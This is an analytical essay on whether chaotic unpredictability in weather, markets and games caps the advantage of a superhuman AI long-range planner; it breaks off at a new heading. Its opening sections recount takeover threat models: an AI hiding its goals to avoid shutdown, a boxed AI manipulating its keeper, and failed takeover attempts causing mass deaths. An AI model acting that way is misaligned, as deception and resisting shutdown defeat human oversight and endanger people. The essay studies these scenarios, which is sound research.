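# Does chaotic unpredictability limit what a superhuman long-range planner could gain?

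## What the argument says and where its two conclusions part

Long-range planning means choosing what to do now to get a result years from now. Governments do it when they decide how a country will get its electricity in twenty years, and companies do it when they prepare for a market that does not exist yet. The planner estimates what each option would lead to, including how other people will respond, and picks one. Nobody can judge the choice with much confidence until its results are known. In programming and engineering, by contrast, a test or a calculation usually shows within hours or weeks whether the work is good. Short-horizon skill here means ability at work that can be checked this quickly.

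Planning is prominent in the case that advanced AI could be dangerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sketches how one or more AI systems might take over, meaning that they gain lasting control over humanity against its will. In his scenario, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself, and in time it does most of that work alone and becomes far more capable than people. It then prepares covertly, using what he calls its "strategizing superpower" to develop a robust plan for its long-term goals, perhaps while hiding those goals so that nobody shuts it down. It acts openly only when it no longer needs to hide.

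Strategizing is one of six such superpowers. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* describes it as the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, and lists it with hacking, social manipulation, technology research, economic productivity and an AI's ability to make itself more intelligent. The guide notes that Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. According to a seminar outline, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, this chapter supplies the book's claim that a superintelligence would be able to bring humans under its control, while other chapters argue that it might well want to.

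People have doubted the means since the book was published. In a review quoted in the reading-group guide, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He doesn't offer a mechanism in the quoted passage. Unpredictability could be one for strategizing in particular, because if nobody can see far ahead, there may be little room for one strategist to be better than another.

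### Why foresight might run out

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make this case at length in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of science, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone may build an AI that plans over years. But they doubt that such a system would have much of an advantage, because people will have AI tools that do short tasks very well. The relevant contest is therefore between a long-range AI planner and humans with those tools. For the planner to win, they argue, AIs with long-term goals would have to dominate every other kind of AI in several key domains.

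They doubt this because of how forecasting works, which they illustrate with a cartoon graph. The further off an event is, the more inherent uncertainty surrounds it, and the more skill, data and computing power a forecaster needs to do as well as that uncertainty allows. Many real systems have a prediction horizon, a finite distance into the future past which even a very sophisticated forecaster does no better than a baseline forecast. A baseline forecast is an estimate from long-run averages or past frequencies that takes little skill to make. The error of the best forecast grows with distance into the future until it reaches the baseline's error, then levels off.

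Barak and Edelman use weather as their model case. A forecaster can say a lot about tomorrow's rain, but for a particular day next year she can offer little beyond the seasonal average. They think macroeconomic forecasting behaves in much the same way. They also cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that are hopeless or that a rule of thumb can answer, and to focus on those of intermediate difficulty.

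Barak and Edelman infer from the shape of the line that improving a planner's ability to process information adds less and less accuracy as the horizon lengthens, and eventually none. Elaborate strategies suffer most because they depend on long branching trees of moves and countermoves ("three-dimensional chess", in the essay's phrase). Barak and Edelman add Swedish data on leaders' test scores and a thought experiment about an AI chief executive, but their argument rests mainly on the claim about prediction. The graph is a cartoon, however, so it can't be used to determine where the line goes flat. For the events that matter to a takeover, that could be after two weeks or after twenty years, and a better forecaster may have a large advantage at every horizon before that point.

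In mathematics, a system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent (λ), so that nobody can predict its state far in the future. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that the systems they have in mind need not meet every formal requirement, although sensitivity to the starting conditions is crucial. They base their claim more loosely on long time spans and on the interactions of large numbers of people, each hard to predict. Theorems about chaos therefore do not automatically apply to the claim, and it has to be judged by how forecasts of human affairs turn out in practice. Barak and Edelman present it only as more likely true than false. In the copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, they add that the views fit Barak better than Edelman.

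In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) start with the most extreme case, a mind whose intelligence, memory and computing power are limited only by the laws of physics. They wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined something similar in 1814, an intellect that sees the whole future because it knows every force and the position of every object. Heninger and Johnson reply that in a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present is not enough for approximate knowledge of the future. A clever enough mind could reduce the uncertainty that comes from instruments and omitted influences, but no mind could remove the uncertainty that comes from quantum effects. If chaos magnifies that quantum uncertainty to the scale of everyday events, it limits prediction for any intelligence.

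They call this a "low ceiling". A related term, headroom, is the gap between the best skilled humans and the best performance possible at a task. Headroom can be small because a task is easy, as in tic-tac-toe, where most people learn as children to force a draw, or because it is so hard that nobody could ever be very good at it. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives pinball as an example of a task that is too hard. After a few bounces, neither a human nor a machine can predict the ball's path, so neither can plan the next shot. Chess lies between these extremes and has plenty of headroom, as computers have shown since 1997.

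AI Impacts also notes that a machine could still beat a human at pinball by reacting faster or by hitting the ball so as to avoid the most chaotic parts of the board. High scores may therefore be possible even though the ball can be predicted only a short way ahead.

Heninger and Johnson acknowledge limits to their proof. In simple chaotic systems, the statistics remain predictable even when the exact course of events does not, and a superintelligence might be better than people at working out those statistics. It might also find patterns that people have missed. Most systems people care about are messier than the textbook cases, which makes it harder to prove anything about them.

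Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a version of the same argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He lists "intrinsic complexity" among the factors that limit what intelligence can do. Some things are inherently unpredictable, he writes, and even the most powerful AI could not predict them substantially better than people or computers do today. His example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects that attract one another by gravity. Because errors compound exponentially, an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only a little.

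Amodei does not support the whole argument, however. In the same essay he rejects as implausible the view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. His main case is biology, where he names intrinsic complexity as one of the chief obstacles. Yet he guesses that with many more talented researchers, the field's major discoveries could come ten times as fast or more, because discoveries such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR cut through the complexity. So someone can believe that chaos limits prediction and still expect a great deal from intelligence. At the other extreme, Landgrebe and Smith hold that AI systems more powerful than humans are impossible. The argument from unpredictability does not depend on that claim, since it is compatible with machines that outdo people at nearly everything except looking far ahead.

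### The argument in numbered steps

None of these writers sets the argument out formally. Put together from what they say, it runs as follows:

1. Nobody, however intelligent, can predict distant events well.
2. Planning is worth only as much as prediction allows.
3. Skilled humans are already near the limit of what prediction and planning can achieve.
4. So a superhuman planner would gain little over skilled humans.

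"Skilled humans" here means the best human planners and forecasters, working in teams and with ordinary tools. A superhuman planner is an AI that chooses long-range strategies clearly better than they do. Barak and Edelman also give the humans AI tools, which makes premise 3 easier to defend because the tools may close part of any gap between the humans and the AI.

Premise 1 is the only premise with mathematical support, at least for physical systems such as the atmosphere. Whether it holds for elections, wars and markets, and over what distances, is an empirical question.

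Premise 2 is open to dispute, though it looks like common sense. Heninger and Johnson rely on something close to it when they write that intelligence becomes much less useful without better predictions to plan on. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter maintained that no agent can control more than it can predict. Another replied that people run many activities so inefficiently that a machine could steer them more subtly, towards results that are easy to measure.

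How much chaos limits a planner depends largely on the kind of plan. A fixed plan, which engineers call open-loop, is a sequence of actions chosen in advance and not revised. AI Impacts describes a takeover story that relies on such a plan. An AI confined to a box says something to its keeper, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice. This leads, through a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow, to factories that build lethal nanomachines. AI Impacts says chaos makes this story ridiculous because the outcome depends at some point on something unpredictable. On the same page, it concedes that few people base their worries on this story.

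A plan with feedback, or closed-loop plan, is a rule that chooses each action after observing the results of earlier ones. It depends less on prediction than a fixed plan does. AI Impacts gives the example of cloud seeding, which offers partial control over a chaotic atmosphere if operators keep adjusting it from day to day. If premise 2 is true only of fixed plans, it has little bearing on a capable planner, who would be unlikely to use one.

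The conclusion depends on premise 3, which makes the comparison with humans. Premises 1 and 2 establish at most that there is a ceiling, not how far below it people are. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still far too hot for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone. AI Impacts objects more specifically to Barak and Edelman that even where detailed prediction fails, somebody has to find the best rules of thumb and work out how to apply them, which is hard. On that view, Barak and Edelman have given a reason to expect a smaller gap between humans and a superintelligence than one might have thought, but they have not shown that the gap is close to zero.

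A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only one superior strategy, so the sceptic has to show that none exists. That standard seems slightly too demanding, because an AI also has to recognise the strategy as superior before acting, which takes prediction. But even if returns diminish on average, a better planner could still gain a great deal in a few situations.

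### How high the curve lies

If the argument works, its implications for danger are less obvious than they look. A simple graph, which none of the writers above draws, helps show why. The horizontal axis is planning skill, and the vertical axis is the chance that an attempted takeover succeeds. Everything else is held constant, including the AI's short-horizon skill, its speed, the number of copies running and the state of human defences. P(s) is the chance of success at planning skill s, and h is the planning skill of skilled humans.

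Step 4 is then the claim that the curve is nearly flat above h, meaning that P(s) − P(h) is small for any s above h. The premises don't determine the value of P(h). To use invented numbers, the argument is consistent with a curve that rises from 70% at human level to 72% far above it, and also with one that rises from 1% to 1.5%.

People draw two different conclusions from the same four steps, depending on whether the curve lies high or low. If it lies high, planning at the level of skilled humans is already enough, so a catastrophe would need no superhuman planner. An AI with ordinary strategic judgement and exceptional ability at hacking or weapons research would already be dangerous, and it would be a mistake to wait for a superhuman strategist before taking precautions. If the curve lies low, people draw the more reassuring conclusion that no takeover plan is reliable, however good the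 planner.

The curve's height depends on everything that the graph holds constant. More short-horizon skill on the AI's side raises the whole curve, and better defences lower it. Barak and Edelman lean towards a low curve, for reasons that have little to do with chaos. They suggest, for example, that people with AI tools could keep attackers away from sensitive resources by making much wider use of formally verified systems, which are mathematically proven to behave as specified. Someone who accepted all they say about forecasting could doubt this and put the curve much higher.

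There is also a middle case, in which the chance of success is a flat 30%. No plan is then reliable in any ordinary sense, but an AI that plans no better than a good human team still has a frightening chance of success. Whether it would try at those odds depends on what it stands to lose.

The graph so far covers only takeover. Catastrophe is a wider category that means the death or permanent disempowerment of most people, whether or not any AI ends up in control. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, makes a similar distinction with the term "major strategic advantage", meaning enough of an advantage to put human society at catastrophic risk. For example, an AI might act too early, on a plan that kills hundreds of millions of people. That is fewer than "most people", but the point still applies, because an AI can do enormous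 damage in a failed attempt to take control. The graph therefore needs a second curve for catastrophe, at least as high as the one for takeover and perhaps well above it. Both conclusions could then be true, since a fairly ordinary planner might be able to cause a catastrophe even if no planner could reliably take control of the world.

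## How fast prediction fails in a chaotic system

The mathematics of chaos is the best support for premise 1, that nobody can predict distant events well. A simple rule shows how chaos arises. It replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to the result, and so on. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.9943, and the numbers never settle into a repeating pattern. The rule involves no randomness, but if a second sequence starts from 0.300001, the gap between the two doubles at each step on average, and after about twenty steps it is as large as the numbers themselves.

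### The horizon formula

If two states start a small distance δ apart, then while they remain close, the distance between them after a time t is about δe^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. In a chaotic system λ is positive, so the distance doubles in a time of ln 2 divided by λ. If λ is 0.35 per day, for example, errors double about every two days.

A forecaster never knows the starting state exactly, so let δ be her error at the start and Δ the largest error she can tolerate. Her forecast fails at the time T when δe^(λT) reaches Δ. Dividing both sides by δ and taking logarithms gives

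T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ is the error of the baseline forecast, then T is the prediction horizon.

Suppose that errors double every two days and that the starting error is 1% of the tolerable size. The error can then grow a hundredfold before the forecast fails. That takes between six and seven doublings, so the forecast horizon T is about 13 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would allow about ten more doublings, which adds only about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20. Heninger and Johnson describe these as logarithmic returns.

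A better forecaster can't change λ, because it is a property of the system. She can reduce δ by getting more out of the same instruments, and she can use a better model that adds less error as the forecast runs. A given reduction in error extends the forecast by a fixed number of doubling times. Cutting the starting error to a tenth adds 3.3 doubling times, which is just under a week in this example. In a system whose errors doubled every two years, the same improvement would add more than six years. Each further extension takes a multiple of the previous effort, but its length depends on the system, so the formula alone doesn't show that a better forecaster gains little. Whether societies have anything like a doubling time is a separate question.

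### Lorenz's finite limit

The formula sets no final limit, because better measurements always extend the forecast, even if they must become impractically precise. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a stronger limit in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969). He argued that some fluids follow deterministic laws, yet no observer could distinguish them from fluids that behave partly by chance.

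His reasoning starts from the fact that the atmosphere moves on many scales at once. A weather front can stretch for a thousand kilometres, a thunderstorm for ten or so, and a gust for a few metres. Small motions are short-lived, so an error about a gust doubles much sooner than an error about a front. Errors also spread from small scales to larger ones. According to the summary of the theory in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the range of prediction is finite under those two conditions.

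A sum shows why. Imagine forecasters who can measure everything down to a certain size and nothing smaller. They improve their instruments until they can see features half that size. Errors now start one step further down, and the time they take to climb that step is the time the forecasters have gained. The next halving gains less, because errors climb faster at the smaller scale. For the kind of turbulence that Lorenz emphasised, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to its size raised to the power 2/3. Each halving of size therefore multiplies the gain by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the first halving gains a time t, infinitely many halvings gain

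t + 0.63t + 0.63²t + 0.63³t + … = t/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7t

The first five halvings supply nine tenths of this total. If the first added five days to the forecast (an illustrative figure), perfect instruments would add 13.5 days. Under the simple formula, each halving adds the same amount of time, so the sum grows without limit. In Lorenz's case, no single λ describes the system, because the growth rate rises as the error shrinks.

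The result depends on the ratio staying below one, which depends on how the atmosphere's energy is divided among the scales. Physicists describe this division with a spectrum, in which the energy at wavenumber k (the number of waves that fit into a given distance) is proportional to k^(−p). The turnover time then varies as size to the power (3 − p)/2. With p = 5/3, this gives the exponent 2/3 used above. With p = 3, the exponent is zero, so every halving adds the same amount of time and this mechanism sets no limit. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) reports that the atmosphere's spectrum has p near 3 at large scales and near 5/3 below about 400 kilometres. The finite limit therefore comes from the smaller scales.

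Critics have objected to Lorenz's model more than to his conclusion. The main objection, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model*, is the mismatch between his equation, which describes two-dimensional flow, and the 5/3 spectrum he emphasised in his results. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) challenges his conclusion with a two-dimensional model in which interactions among many scales can make the large-scale motion more predictable.

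Lorenz (1975) pointed out that theory guarantees the eventual loss of predictability but gives no rate, so the first estimates of the range of prediction came from simple computer models. The usual method, which Lorenz (1982) describes, is to run a model from two nearly identical starting states and treat one run as the truth and the other as the forecast. This measures how fast errors would grow for someone with a perfect model, but it can't show whether errors grow at the same rate in the real atmosphere.

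Selz and Craig used a modern version of this method. They ran ICON, a physics-based weather model, on a 2.5-kilometre grid, which is fine enough to simulate storm clouds directly. The runs differed at the start by a thousandth of the uncertainty in today's forecasts. Within 12 hours, the variance of the winds across the runs grew about 100,000-fold. After about two days, growth slowed to one doubling a day.

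They explain this with a three-stage account from earlier research. Tiny errors first grow rapidly where warm, moist air rises and condenses, so that within 6 to 12 hours the forecast has individual clouds in the wrong places. Waves in the air then carry the disturbance outwards. Finally, the errors grow through ordinary weather systems until, after about two weeks, they reach even the largest weather patterns on the planet. Meteorologists often use "butterfly effect" only for this whole process, in which smaller errors grow faster, rather than for sensitivity to the starting state in general. The fine-grid runs lasted only three days, however, so the two-week figure depends on theory and other simulations.

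### The forecasting record

Weather forecasts have still improved steadily. In a 2015 review, the meteorologists Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet put the gain at about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. Heninger and Johnson also note that the improvement looks linear. They guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder.

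The horizon formula makes that guess plausible. Selz and Craig's doubling time of one day applies to the variance, which is a squared quantity, so the typical error in the wind doubles about every two days, as in the worked example. At that rate, gaining one more day of skill requires cutting the starting error by about 30%. If better starting data had produced the whole gain, forecasters would have had to halve their starting errors every twenty years. They also improved their models, so the true reduction may have been smaller.

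Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than historical averages for the same place. A simulation that has lost track of the weather is in effect describing some other day of the same season, and the mean squared difference between two unrelated days is twice that between one such day and the average. Forecasters get around this by running many simulations from slightly different starts and averaging them. Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) found skill out to about 23 days with this method, though a forecast that far ahead is smoothed and doesn't describe one particular day.

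*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) summarises the main estimates of how much further ahead single forecasts could reach. The two-week figure goes back to Charney and colleagues in 1966, who extrapolated from a crude global model in which errors doubled every five days. Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts to about 15 days in the mid-latitudes, where most of Europe and the United States lie. In other simulations, with grids fine enough to represent storm clouds, errors levelled off after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

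These numbers leave some room for forecasts to improve. Fairly large errors in the big weather patterns limit most forecasts today, and Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that such errors may often limit forecasts of smaller features too. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect takes over only once starting errors fall to about a tenth of their current size. Until then, reducing those errors extends forecasts by roughly the amount the simple formula gives. After that, Lorenz's limit would apply, and a second tenfold reduction would extend forecasts much less than the first.

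### What machine learning has changed

Since about 2022, machine-learning models have changed how meteorologists forecast. Most are neural networks that contain no equations of physics and learn from about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead. Forecasters look further ahead by feeding each prediction back into the model. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models have outperformed the best physics-based ones at lead times of up to 10 days and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

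Few people expected neural networks to learn to forecast the weather from the records we have. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data would require about 10^30 years of records. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the archive for a day almost identical to today and predict that the same weather would follow. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how the weather changes, and they can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere. The estimate was wrong because it assumed a particular method, not because it overstated the atmosphere's complexity. Claims about what no forecaster could ever do may be wrong for the same reason.

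So far, though, the new models have made forecasts somewhat better and reduced the computing they require without extending their useful range very much. In tests by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, Pangu-Weather, one of the early successes, gave useful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns for 9.3 days, still well short of two weeks.

These models take so little computing power that researchers would like to use them to study the limit of prediction, but that works only if errors grow in them as they do in the atmosphere. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig tested Pangu-Weather with starting differences a thousandth the size of today's uncertainty. After three days, the variance in its winds had only tripled, leaving it five orders of magnitude below that in the physics-based simulation. Taken at face value,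 this result would imply that perfect measurements allow unlimited prediction. With starting errors of realistic size, Pangu-Weather behaved much more like the physics-based model.

Selz and Craig's 2026 study covered six AI models, including Pangu-Weather, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, errors did not grow rapidly at first. In others they did, but they appeared as noise all over the globe instead of concentrating where it was raining. In two models, the rapid growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip, so it had come from rounding in the hardware. Chen and colleagues then examined four models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales in all four, but the fast early growth at small scales was again too weak. All three studies began from the weather of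 26 June 2021, a narrow sample, although the simulations covered the whole globe.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both the missing butterfly effect and the good forecasts to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a standard toy system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than one trained on everything, but its Lyapunov exponent was about eight times too small. Pangu-Weather, which has versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time, showed the same trade-off. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1, error growth became more realistic, but the forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. The toy system is the cleaner evidence, because shorter steps also require more steps, which gives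 the network's own errors more chances to accumulate.

A Lyapunov exponent can be a poor measure of the forecast horizon in a system with many scales, because the fastest-growing errors are in the finest detail and stop growing while they are still tiny compared with a weather front. A forecaster who wants only the broad pattern can sometimes do better by learning only the average effect of the fine detail.

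### A test of the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind, to test whether any starting state would have led to a good forecast far beyond the two-week limit. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, first for the opening two days and then for increasingly long periods.

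The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the worst case improved by 77%. Vonich and Hakim also fitted a smaller set of 61 cases over up to 32 days, and those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and beat chance for 33. The adjustments were no larger than the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. They conclude that large-scale weather may be predictable for at least a month and that errors in small-scale motion may affect it only weakly.

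Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting states required knowing the outcome. When Vonich and Hakim applied only the average of all their corrections, which a forecaster could have used in advance, the error fell by just 1–2%. Chaos may even have helped them, because when small changes have large effects later, someone who already knows the outcome can adjust the starting state to reach it.

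Testing the improved starting states in a different model is a fairer check. They reduced the error at four days by 21% in Pangu-Weather, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the corrections therefore seem to describe the real atmosphere better, while many compensate for GraphCast's own faults. An earlier case study of the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest found similar gains in both models, but the larger sample deserves more weight. Vonich and Hakim argue that their method did not simply exploit quirks of the network, because the average corrections strengthen the circulation of air in the tropics, which makes physical sense.

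GraphCast is one of the models that lack a realistic butterfly effect, so results from it can't establish that the real atmosphere lacks one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that similar networks can even learn to run the weather backwards, with useful skill 6.5 days into the past, although physical equations for the atmosphere break down when run in reverse. The networks evidently follow a smoother version of the weather than the real one. Vonich and Hakim have made it less certain that the two-week limit is a law of nature, but they haven't given forecasters a way past it. They say that finding such starting states in real time remains an open problem.

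### What stays predictable

A forecaster who can no longer predict the exact state of a chaotic system may still know a lot about its long-run behavior. Under the calculator rule from the start of this section, knowing the starting number to six digits isn't enough to predict the hundredth number. But for almost every starting number, the long-run average is 0.5, about one number in five falls below 0.1, and every number stays between 0 and 1. These facts apply equally to the tenth number and the millionth.

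Weather works similarly. Paris will almost certainly be warmer next July than in January. An engineer designing a storm drain needs to know how often heavy rain falls and how heavy it gets, not the dates. Sometimes averages even allow precise predictions at a larger scale. The paths of individual air molecules become unpredictable after a few collisions, yet the pressure in a tyre is easy to calculate.

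Variables that change slowly also extend the range of useful forecasts. The upper ocean warms and cools over months, so an unusually warm tropical Pacific can shift the odds of a wet or dry season well beyond the range of forecasts for any single day. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report promising early results from learned models at these longer ranges. Some of these models closely reproduce the climate statistics of the detailed simulations they were trained on.

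Extreme events are harder to predict because records of past weather contain few examples of the rarest ones and none of unprecedented ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models. Outside influences can also change a system's statistics, as greenhouse gases change the climate's. Forecasters can often predict such a change from its cause, but a model that leaves out important variables may get the response wrong.

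Heninger and Johnson describe two cases in which chaos affects the statistics themselves. In non-stationary chaos, the averages and typical behaviour drift unpredictably over time. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into different long-run patterns depending on where it starts, so a small initial error can make a forecast wrong about the averages as well as the details. Some regularities may survive even then, such as how a turbulent fluid's energy is divided among eddies of different sizes.

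Both cases make forecasting harder for everyone, but they don't necessarily narrow the gap between a good forecaster and a mediocre one. A baseline forecast relies on past frequencies, so it also goes wrong when those frequencies stop applying. Someone who can't predict the change but notices it early will then do better than someone still using the old averages.

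## Whether societies are unpredictable in the same way

Unlike a storm, a bank run may change course because someone forecast it. People who hear that others are about to withdraw their money may hurry to withdraw their own. Social scientists also have nothing like the equations of fluid motion, or an agreed Lyapunov exponent for wars and elections, so they can't use the horizon formula to calculate when forecasts of human affairs stop being useful. The evidence comes instead from experiments on people who influence one another, models of competition, and contests in which many teams try to predict the same events.

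It matters why a forecast fails. The forecaster may lack information that somebody could have collected, or may not have found the best way to use it, and then a superhuman planner might do better than skilled humans. But if nothing that anyone could have known beforehand settles the outcome, the planner has no advantage. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, describe this split with a standard measure of accuracy:

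R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

Perfect forecasts score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. If a forecaster knew everything relevant that could be known in advance and used it perfectly, the shortfall from 1 would be due to luck. No one ever does this, so researchers have to estimate how much of the error is due to luck.

### Songs that win by accident

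Hit songs sell many times more than the average song, yet record companies often fail to pick them. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested whether this happens because people copy one another (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. They divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

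The eight worlds amount to eight runs of history from the same starting point. A song's market share differed more between worlds than between groups of people who had chosen independently, so success depended on more than the songs themselves. Quality, which the researchers measured by a song's popularity among the independent listeners, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A second experiment strengthened the social signal by listing the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid, and success became more unequal and harder to predict.

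A few chance downloads early on can make a song look popular, which brings it more listeners and more downloads. This resembles chaos, except that the uncertainty is greatest at the beginning. Listeners copy one another, which makes the result hard to predict at first. Once a song has a clear lead, the same copying helps keep it in front, so an observer who waits a little can forecast its later popularity quite well.

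Salganik, Dodds and Watts argue that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not have removed this unpredictability, since the worlds had the same songs and indistinguishable populations. This is true of knowledge about what people in general like, but someone who knew who would arrive in what order, and what each person would do on seeing the counts, might have predicted more. Even a very capable planner is unlikely to have that information about a real market. Copying is probably also stronger in real markets than in the experiment, where participants could take part only once and could not discuss the songs.

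### Rivals who keep adapting

Competition can make behaviour unpredictable too. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who notices that her opponent favours rock will play paper more often, and the opponent will then shift towards scissors. The two may end up playing each move a third of the time, or they may go on chasing each other indefinitely. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied which of these happens in games with far more moves. Their simulated players, Alice and Bob, each have 50 moves to choose from and keep a score Q for each one, which they update at every step:

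new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current strategy

They then play each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). The number α sets how quickly they forget, and β sets how strongly they favour moves that have done well. Economists have found that rules like this describe fairly well how people learn in simple games. Galla and Farmer drew the payoffs at random so that their results would describe typical complicated games.

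In some games, both players' strategies settled down, but in many others they cycled or changed chaotically, and a move might go almost unused for a long time before suddenly becoming a favourite. Strategies tended to settle when players had short memories and one player's gain was the other's loss, but not when players had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model from two players to any number p. If payoffs are unrelated and there are very many moves, they found, the players settle on a single outcome only when

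α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. So if β stays the same, ten players have to forget three times as fast as two in order to settle. In purely competitive games, two players settle as long as they forget anything at all, but three or more can remain in chaos even then. When players with long memories share interests, they usually do settle, but on one of many possible outcomes. That is closer to the music market than to the weather.

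These results show that adaptation can produce chaos, and that having many rivals makes it more likely. They don't establish how often this happens in real societies. Laws, contracts and geography give real payoffs a structure that the simulations' random payoffs lack. The simulated players also learn only from past payoffs, whereas real ones can reason about what a rival will do next or agree on a truce. Galla and Farmer note that the α and β values measured in experiments with people lie near or inside the chaotic region, but most of those experiments used simple games.

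Nothing in the model is random once the game begins, so somebody who knew the payoffs, the learning rule and the current strategies could calculate the next moves, although small errors in that knowledge would limit how far ahead the calculation worked. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are "inherently unlearnable" for an observer who has only the record of past play, because no realistic record would contain enough situations similar to the present one. Neural networks overcame the same obstacle in weather forecasting, but the conjecture may still be true of games, because the other players can change their behaviour once somebody starts to exploit it.

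### Public forecasts and future inventions

The economist Oskar Morgenstern pointed out in the 1920s that people who hear an economic forecast may act on it and so make it wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper later called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that Oedipus would kill his father. Because his father abandoned him to prevent this, Oedipus didn't recognise his father and killed him.

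A public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Suppose a forecaster announces that a share x of drivers will take the motorway tomorrow, and that the share who then take it is f(x). The announcement is correct if f(x) = x. If many drivers avoid a road that they expect to be busy, f might be 0.8 − 0.6x, and the forecaster can safely announce 50%. If f has no sudden jumps, at least one correct announcement exists, because the graph of f is a continuous line from the left side of a square to the right side, and it has to meet the diagonal, where f(x) = x. The forecaster does have to know how people will respond, which is hard, but better data can help with that.

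Sometimes more than one forecast could come true if everyone believed it. A bank might survive or collapse depending on which people expect, so a trusted forecaster would partly choose the outcome. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes an experiment of this kind, in which researchers secretly inverted the popularity ranking in an online music market with 12,207 participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole. Where people copy one another, someone who controls what they believe about others can make an outcome more likely, even if they couldn't have predicted it without intervening. Advertisers and propagandists have long known this, so it doesn't by itself favour a superhuman planner.

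A planner who keeps its forecasts secret also avoids the Oedipus effect until it acts. Central banks and election pollsters rarely have that option.

Popper made a different argument about inventions. He reasoned that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will know in future, because anyone who could describe a discovery in full today would already have made it. Since the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, he concluded that nobody can predict that course either. No amount of data removes this uncertainty, which applies to an AI's own future discoveries as well as to people's.

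But Popper's argument concerns the content of discoveries, and people can often plan without knowing it. For decades, electronics firms planned on the number of transistors on a chip doubling every few years, although they didn't know which inventions would make that possible. Unforeseeable inventions also don't affect everyone equally. Whoever makes an important invention knows about it before their rivals, who have to adjust their plans afterwards. If an AI made many of the inventions, unforeseeable technology would upset human plans more often than its own.

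### Predicting individual lives

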